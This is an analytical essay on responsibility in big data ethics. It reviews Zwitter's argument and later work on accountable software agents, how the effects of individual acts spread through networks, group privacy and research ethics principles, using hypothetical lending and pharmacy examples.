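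Floridi also worries that careful people will respond to such responsibility by withdrawing, while reckless people carry on. If the rule covered phone owners, the most considerate residents might stop sharing their locations, and the broker would calculate Eastfield's score from the remaining residents' data.

### Before and after something goes wrong

A company could also try to catch the problem while its staff are deciding what to do with the data. Leonelli (2016), in *Locating ethics in data science*, proposes this for research, drawing on her studies of how data move between laboratories and databases. She defines responsibility as the duty, usually attached to a role, to make sure a task goes well, and accountability as the duty to justify an action to others afterwards. She concedes that holding individual contributors accountable could seem unfair, because they often lack the means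 to judge a decision's consequences when they make it.

Yet small technical decisions can do serious harm. Leonelli describes a family in Kansas whose house became the default location for any US internet address that a service could not locate. Law enforcement officers looking for scammers and identity thieves kept turning up there.

She wants everyone who handles data to take some responsibility according to their role, and to discuss the ethics of their choices regularly, for example when they select a data format or decide what to publish. Her model is the oversight of animal experiments in Britain, where inspectors with medical or veterinary degrees discuss the details of projects with the researchers. She prefers this to general checklists, which she thinks have turned ethics in clinical trials into a "tick-box" exercise. At the broker, this discussion could happen when an analyst first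 suggests scoring neighbourhoods, before any lender has seen the result.

Leonelli's evidence comes from scientific research, where people have their own reasons to want reliable data. A broker earns money by selling the scores, so its staff might talk themselves into approving them. Outside inspectors would therefore matter more at a broker than in a laboratory, but Leonelli leaves open how a government should organise them.

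In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) examine how software agents, programs that act with some autonomy, could take part in finding out what happened after a failure and putting it right. They acknowledge the problem of many hands in group activities but leave it to the large existing literature on assigning responsibility. They ask instead what records an agent should keep, how it should explain itself and when it should demand explanations from others.

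In their fictional example, a robot delivers supplies hours late after an earthquake. The human operator questions the robots and learns that one had blocked the route because it was rescuing casualties, and that a rule had stopped the delivery robot from requesting a new map. The operator changes the rule and postpones maintenance so that drones can make more mapping flights. A few days later several drones break down, and an inquiry finds that the operator had not consulted a technician. The example shows how a remedy can cause a new failure, but it is not evidence that such a system would work.

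Cranefield and Oren also separate remedies from liability. A contractor who followed every safety rule may not be liable for an accident, but a tribunal can still recommend new precautions. They list four kinds of remedy: correcting the failure, compensating those harmed, preventing a repetition and punishing those responsible. Only the last clearly requires someone to be at fault. The lender could reconsider the applications from Eastfield and compensate people it had refused, and the broker could stop selling neighbourhood scores, before investigators had worked out whom to blame.

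### A new ethics or a new allocation?

Existing ethics can handle most of the Eastfield case. Lewis, a strict individualist, would excuse Ana and hold responsible the people who knowingly excluded her neighbourhood, and he would let the law treat their companies as single persons. If users know little and companies know and control a lot, more of the responsibility belongs to the companies. This changes who is responsible but not the conditions for being responsible. Those conditions must cover culpable ignorance, which Lewis handles badly, but ordinary ethics already covers it, as the example of John and his unread sign shows.

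Zwitter's case for something new is stronger when nobody makes a harmful choice. Suppose there is no broker, and hundreds of small lenders each avoid a few streets for individually sensible reasons. Eastfield could end up with no lender, although none of them meant to exclude it or knew what the others were doing. Under ordinary ethics, there may be nobody to blame, and that may be the right conclusion. But once someone has shown the lenders the pattern, they can no longer plead ignorance, and by Parfit's argument each has a reason to help change it, however small their own share. Before that, Eastfield needs someone whose job is to look for such patterns, and a way to pay for repairing the harm when nobody is at fault. Governments can provide both without deciding that Ana, or any of the lenders, was guilty.

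## How has later work used and challenged the article?

In his short version, Zwitter wrote that big data has an underestimated impact on "the individual's ability to understand its potential". *Responsible Data Governance of Neuroscience Big Data* (Fothergill, Knight and colleagues, 2019) cites him as saying that the use of big data has an underestimated impact on individuals and groups. Leaving out the words about understanding turns a claim about agency into a claim about risk. These claims differ because people could understand what they had agreed to and still be harmed more than anyone expects, or they could be unharmed but unable to make informed decisions.

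Fothergill and colleagues had good reason to care about risk because they were designing rules for the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European research programme. But Zwitter's original claim would have helped them in a dispute they describe. Some epidemiologists argue that patients have "a reciprocal duty not to oppose" the collection and analysis of their data, because they benefit from medical research. Fothergill and colleagues reply that this ignores differences in power, and that only people with little to fear from exposure can safely volunteer. Zwitter's point about foresight suggests another reply. If nobody can say what researchers will later learn from the data, a duty to share them would require patients to accept risks that nobody can describe.

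### Filed under privacy and data

Ustek-Spilda's *Ethics beyond Data*, a post for the VIRT-EU project, cites Zwitter once, as an example of work on the privacy and security of data. This is odd, because he set privacy aside as a familiar problem. Her interviews with developers of connected devices are closer to his argument. They told her that an insecure kettle can expose a secure doorbell to attack once the two devices work together. The kettle's owner, like the host of a Facebook party, has done something ordinary that may harm someone else.

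Her interviews also suggest that knowing how a device works doesn't guarantee foresight about its effects. When she asked developers to name the most terrible thing that could happen if everyone on the planet adopted their product, they often answered that it would make things more efficient. This complicates Zwitter's argument that users are at a disadvantage because companies know more about data than they do, though he may still be right about the disadvantage.

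Zuber, Kacianka and Gogoll (2022), in *Big data ethics, machine ethics or information ethics?*, discuss Zwitter even more briefly. They cite him as their reference for "data ethics" in a list of ten approaches to the ethics of information technology. To help software developers find the right literature, they arrange the main fields on three levels. The lowest deals with particular technologies and includes big data ethics and AI ethics. The middle level contains computer ethics, mainly for developers, and digital ethics, mainly for users. Information ethics, at the top, covers all of these fields.

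They describe data ethics as concerned with the quality and processing of data and the proper use of statistics. Hardly any of Zwitter's argument is about those things, so a developer who followed this map to his article would find little help with a biased dataset. His worry about what users can understand belongs under digital ethics on the map, and his claims about networks at the top.

None of the three works examines whether networks weaken the link between individual choice and responsibility. The idea that they do has become common in writing about AI. *Ethical theories, governance models, and strategic frameworks for responsible AI adoption*, a 2025 review, recommends theories of "distributed agency", in which firms, customers, designers and developers all share accountability. But this leaves open how much each of them bears, and customers who can't foresee what a system will do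 may bear very little.

### Calculating knock-on effects

Zwitter gave examples of knock-on effects without estimating their size. Makrehchi (2025), in *When Small Acts Scale*, proposes a formula for one kind, in which people copy an act they have seen. Suppose each act reaches b people, and a fraction q of them copy it and pass it on. With each further step, the effect on a person shrinks to a fraction α of what it was. Each step therefore multiplies the effect of the previous one by r = bαq. After d steps, the total effect divided by the direct effect is

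M = 1 + r + r² + … + r^(d−1)

If r is below 1, M never exceeds 1/(1 − r), however far the act spreads. If r is 1, M equals the number of steps. If r is above 1, each step adds more to M than the one before.

Makrehchi applies this to someone who publicly endorses vaccination. With b = 5, α = 0.6 and q = 0.7, r is 2.1, and after six steps the total effect is about 77 times the direct one. If the message carries less weight and fewer people act on it, so that α = 0.3 and q = 0.4, r falls to 0.6 and M can't exceed 2.5. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a modest change in conditions can greatly change the total effect of one person's action.

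The problem is that Makrehchi treats the total as the responsibility of the person who acted first. She did the same thing in both cases, yet her responsibility would fall by a factor of about thirty because booking an appointment had become harder, which she may not have known. The formula has no term for what she could foresee, and Zwitter thinks ordinary users lack that foresight. It also assigns the same late effect in full to everyone along the chain, since each person who passes the act on could count as a first actor too.

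The formula is more useful for judging platforms. A platform can lower b by limiting audiences, α by adding context to a post, q by making sharing harder, and d by letting posts expire. It can also see how far posts usually spread. The formula therefore gives a reason to assign the company more of the responsibility, even though it makes the user's share seem very large.

Makrehchi admits that real networks contain loops, and suggests replacing b with a table of who is connected to whom. If the steps continue indefinitely, this gives the same sum as Bonacich's formula, with β equal to αq and the same upper limit on β. The result is still an average. It estimates how large knock-on effects will be but does not test Zwitter's other claim, that they hit people more at random.

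### What anonymous data reveal about groups

Zwitter's warning to social scientists about anonymous data has a closer counterpart in later work, on group privacy, than his remarks on power do. Group privacy is a group's interest in not being profiled or exposed, even when no member can be identified. A breach of it is easy to confuse with a failure of anonymisation. For example, New York's taxi authority released supposedly anonymous records of 173 million cab rides, and people used them to work out drivers' probable religion, average income and rough home address. That was a failure to protect individuals, which better masking might have prevented.

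Now suppose a pharmacy chain releases the records of 10,000 customers, masked so well that nobody can trace any of them to a person. Of the 400 customers who buy a certain magazine, 100 (25 per cent) also buy antidepressants. Of the other 9,600 customers, 960 (10 per cent) do. An insurer notices the difference and raises its prices for everyone who subscribes to the magazine.

The insurer doesn't know which readers take antidepressants. The three quarters of readers in the data who don't take them also pay more, as do subscribers who have never been to the pharmacy. One reader could not have prevented this by keeping her record out, because the share of readers taking antidepressants would still have been 24.8 per cent if she took them and 25.1 per cent if she didn't.

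Xafis, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *An Ethics Framework for Big Data in Health and Research*, list three ways in which masked data can still expose someone. Others may identify them, discover that they belong to a group such as the patients on a cancer registry, or infer something about them with high confidence. The magazine's readers fit none of these well. A price can be set on a 25 per cent chance, which is far from high confidence.

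### Who speaks for the group?

Puri (2023), in *The Group Right to Mutual Privacy*, argues that people need a collective right against this sort of treatment. By "mutual privacy" he means people's interest in protecting each other's privacy because they share interests and weaknesses. Relatives share genes, friends hold information about each other, and citizens depend on journalists and opposition politicians being able to work without surveillance. People grouped together by an algorithm also share a weakness, since companies can use data about some of them to target the rest.

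One of his examples is FLoC, a system that Google proposed for advertising and later abandoned. It would have put browsers with similar habits into large groups and shown advertisers the habits of a group instead of those of one person. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, warned that the groups might still reflect sensitive characteristics such as mental health, and that advertisers could use the groups to discriminate.

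The main difficulty is that such groups can't easily defend themselves. Their members usually don't know the groups exist. Membership can change from moment to moment, and a person may belong to more than a thousand groups at once. Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, who edited an earlier book on group privacy, concluded that granting rights to every group would be an almost endless task, and that "another way must be found".

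Puri bases the right on a shared interest instead of membership, so nobody needs a list of members. On his definition, people have the right if their shared interests and common vulnerabilities are a sufficient reason to put others under a duty not to violate their mutual privacy. He adds the condition "other things being equal" so that the right can give way to, for instance, scientific research.

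This settles who has the right better than it settles who should exercise it. Puri says that either individuals or representatives could enforce the right, and doesn't choose between them. But the magazine's readers may want opposite things. Those who don't take antidepressants could ask the insurer to check their own medical records and charge them the normal price, while those who do would want the insurer to know less. Puri rightly says that people can share an interest without sharing an opinion, but a representative has to ask for a particular remedy.

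A rule against using magazine subscriptions to set insurance prices would help both sets of readers, and a regulator could enforce it without knowing who they were. Puri reports a similar view from two other philosophers, Michele Loi and Markus Christen. They think that when only a common feature defines a group, the threat to it is the familiar problem of people using general knowledge harmfully. Puri disagrees, but in this case they seem to be right. The insurer's duty would protect the readers, and it makes little difference whether they also hold a right as a group.

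Puri's group right adds more in another of his cases. In 2021 a group of news organisations reported that users of the Pegasus spyware were suspected of targeting journalists, politicians, lawyers and activists. Even if every victim were compensated, other journalists might become afraid to speak to their sources, which would also harm the public. No individual claim covers that harm. But journalists already have unions and editors to speak for them, so the right is more persuasive for groups that can already organise than for the algorithmic groups Puri introduced it to protect.

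He also hopes that thinking of privacy as a shared good will discourage people from giving away their own data while relying on others to be careful. The pharmacy example suggests that this won't be enough, because one careless reader barely changes the figures and so keeps nearly all the benefit of everyone else's caution.

### Does big data need its own principles?

Some critics of calls for a new ethics reject "big data exceptionalism", the view that big data needs ethical principles of its own. Favaretto, De Clercq and colleagues (2020) argue in *First do no harm*, following Rothstein's *Ethical Issues in Big Data Health Research* (2015), that new difficulties are no reason to abandon the foundations of research ethics. For them, these foundations are chiefly the three principles of the Belmont Report, an American document from the 1970s: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.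 Respect for persons is the basis of informed consent, and beneficence requires researchers to weigh benefits against harms.

Some of the best-known scandals support them, because people can object to these cases without a theory of networked agency. In one experiment, researchers altered the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users without proper consent to see whether emotions spread between people. Other researchers used public datasets to identify the street artist Banksy, who had chosen to remain anonymous.

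Favaretto and colleagues also interviewed 39 researchers, 20 in Switzerland and 19 in the United States. They found most of the interviewees by going through the web pages of psychology and sociology departments at all twelve Swiss universities and ten highly ranked American ones. The interviewees were 21 sociologists, 11 psychologists and 7 data scientists, and 34 of them were professors. Twelve of the 39 didn't work with big data or weren't sure whether they did.

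Nineteen of the researchers named informed consent as important for big data research, and fifteen named privacy or anonymity. Only three mentioned the Belmont Report or the Declaration of Helsinki, a similar code for medical research. Favaretto and colleagues conclude that researchers still find the traditional principles a suitable guide. The interviews are reasonable evidence that researchers think in these terms, but not that the principles protect anybody. Researchers trained in one set of rules might well keep naming those rules after the rules had stopped working.

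Several interviewees also had doubts. An American psychologist said it was misguided to let consent "bear the whole weight" when people have no idea what they agree to on Facebook or Twitter. A sociologist said that someone might not mind her tweets or her voting record being public, but might object if a researcher linked them. Another had asked participants to wear Fitbits, and didn't know whether researchers should worry about what the company did with the data.

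Favaretto and colleagues counted ten places where researchers put the duty to protect participants mainly on investigators, and six where researchers said that investigators could not be the only ones responsible. The authors want investigators, companies that own data and review boards to share responsibility, and they ask how far users should too. They thought that this question had not yet entered the ethics debate, but Zwitter, whom they don't cite, had raised much of it six years earlier. They reject the idea of a special ethics for big data but share one of his main concerns.

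The best defence of Zwitter is that rules built around identified people miss harms to groups. Favaretto and colleagues themselves cite one such rule, the Swiss law on human research, which requires no ethics approval for studies of anonymised data. A researcher could therefore discover the link between the magazine and antidepressants without any committee asking what an insurer might do with it. Consent wouldn't solve this either, because even if all 400 readers agreed to the study, subscribers outside it would still pay more.

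Hosseini, Wieczorek and Gordijn (2022), in *Ethical Issues in Social Science Research Employing Big Data*, similarly warn that respecting research subjects may not prevent harm to societies, but they use twelve principles that the ethicist David Resnik had drawn up for science in general. Under one of these, social responsibility, scientists should avoid harming society and take responsibility for the consequences of their research. So established ethics did have a principle that covered the magazine's readers, but it lacked a procedure that would make anyone apply it to anonymous data.

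The dispute is therefore smaller than the word "exceptionalism" suggests. The critics are largely right about principles, and Zwitter is right that the usual safeguards depend on individuals who can understand and refuse the use of their data. Existing principles do little good if researchers don't consult them. Hosseini and colleagues cite a review in which 64 per cent of studies using big data did not discuss ethical issues, mostly on the grounds that the data were public.

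Xafis and colleagues take a middle position. They say that neither consent nor anonymisation is enough by itself any more, and they offer sixteen values to weigh when deciding how to use health data. Nine concern what is at stake and seven concern how to make the decision. None automatically outranks the others, so two committees could use the framework carefully and reach opposite decisions about the pharmacy's records, but both would have to consider the question. The framework is addressed to researchers, policymakers and those who control data, so patients do not have to predict every later use.

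### Where Zwitter went next

Zwitter's own later work also turned to those professionals. In 2015 he and the computer scientist Roberto Zicari proposed principles for the use of data in an open letter, *Data for Humanity*, and he has called for responsibility to shift towards engineers and data scientists. This continues the last step of the 2014 argument, that ethics must guide those who handle data, but it fits less well with the earlier steps. A principle can only guide people who can foresee roughly what they are doing and choose differently, and Zwitter had said that big data undermined these conditions. Under his later proposal the conditions still apply, but responsibility moves to engineers, who are more likely to meet them.

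It is uncertain whether engineers do meet them. Among the developers Ustek-Spilda asked about the worst that could happen, some had firm principles, and one lost business because he refused to add facial recognition that his clients wanted. Others repeated the motto "move fast and break things". Start-ups with small budgets sometimes bought cheaper sensors that they knew might be less secure, so a developer could see a risk and still feel unable to avoid it.

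Zuber and colleagues add that a set of principles has less force among software developers than among doctors. Doctors share the purpose of healing, and licensing bodies can hold them to it. Developers have no single purpose, since they work in every field from banking to medicine, and they usually work without a licence. Unless employers or the law back up the principles, a developer who refuses to do something may be replaced by one who agrees.

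Zwitter seems to have recognised this. By his 2023 interview he was calling for collective measures such as regulating large companies, which would bind employers as well as engineers. The most original part of the 2014 article was its discussion of the unnoticed effects ordinary users have on other people. These users are much less prominent in the later proposal, where they appear mainly as people for others to protect.

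In 2025 Zwitter co-wrote a review of generative AI, which produces text and images, and the metaverse, or shared virtual worlds. These technologies differ from the Facebook likes and Twitter feeds of 2014, but they raise the same problem of foresight. Someone whose photographs help train an image generator is no more able to predict what will come of them than the online shopper in Zwitter's article.
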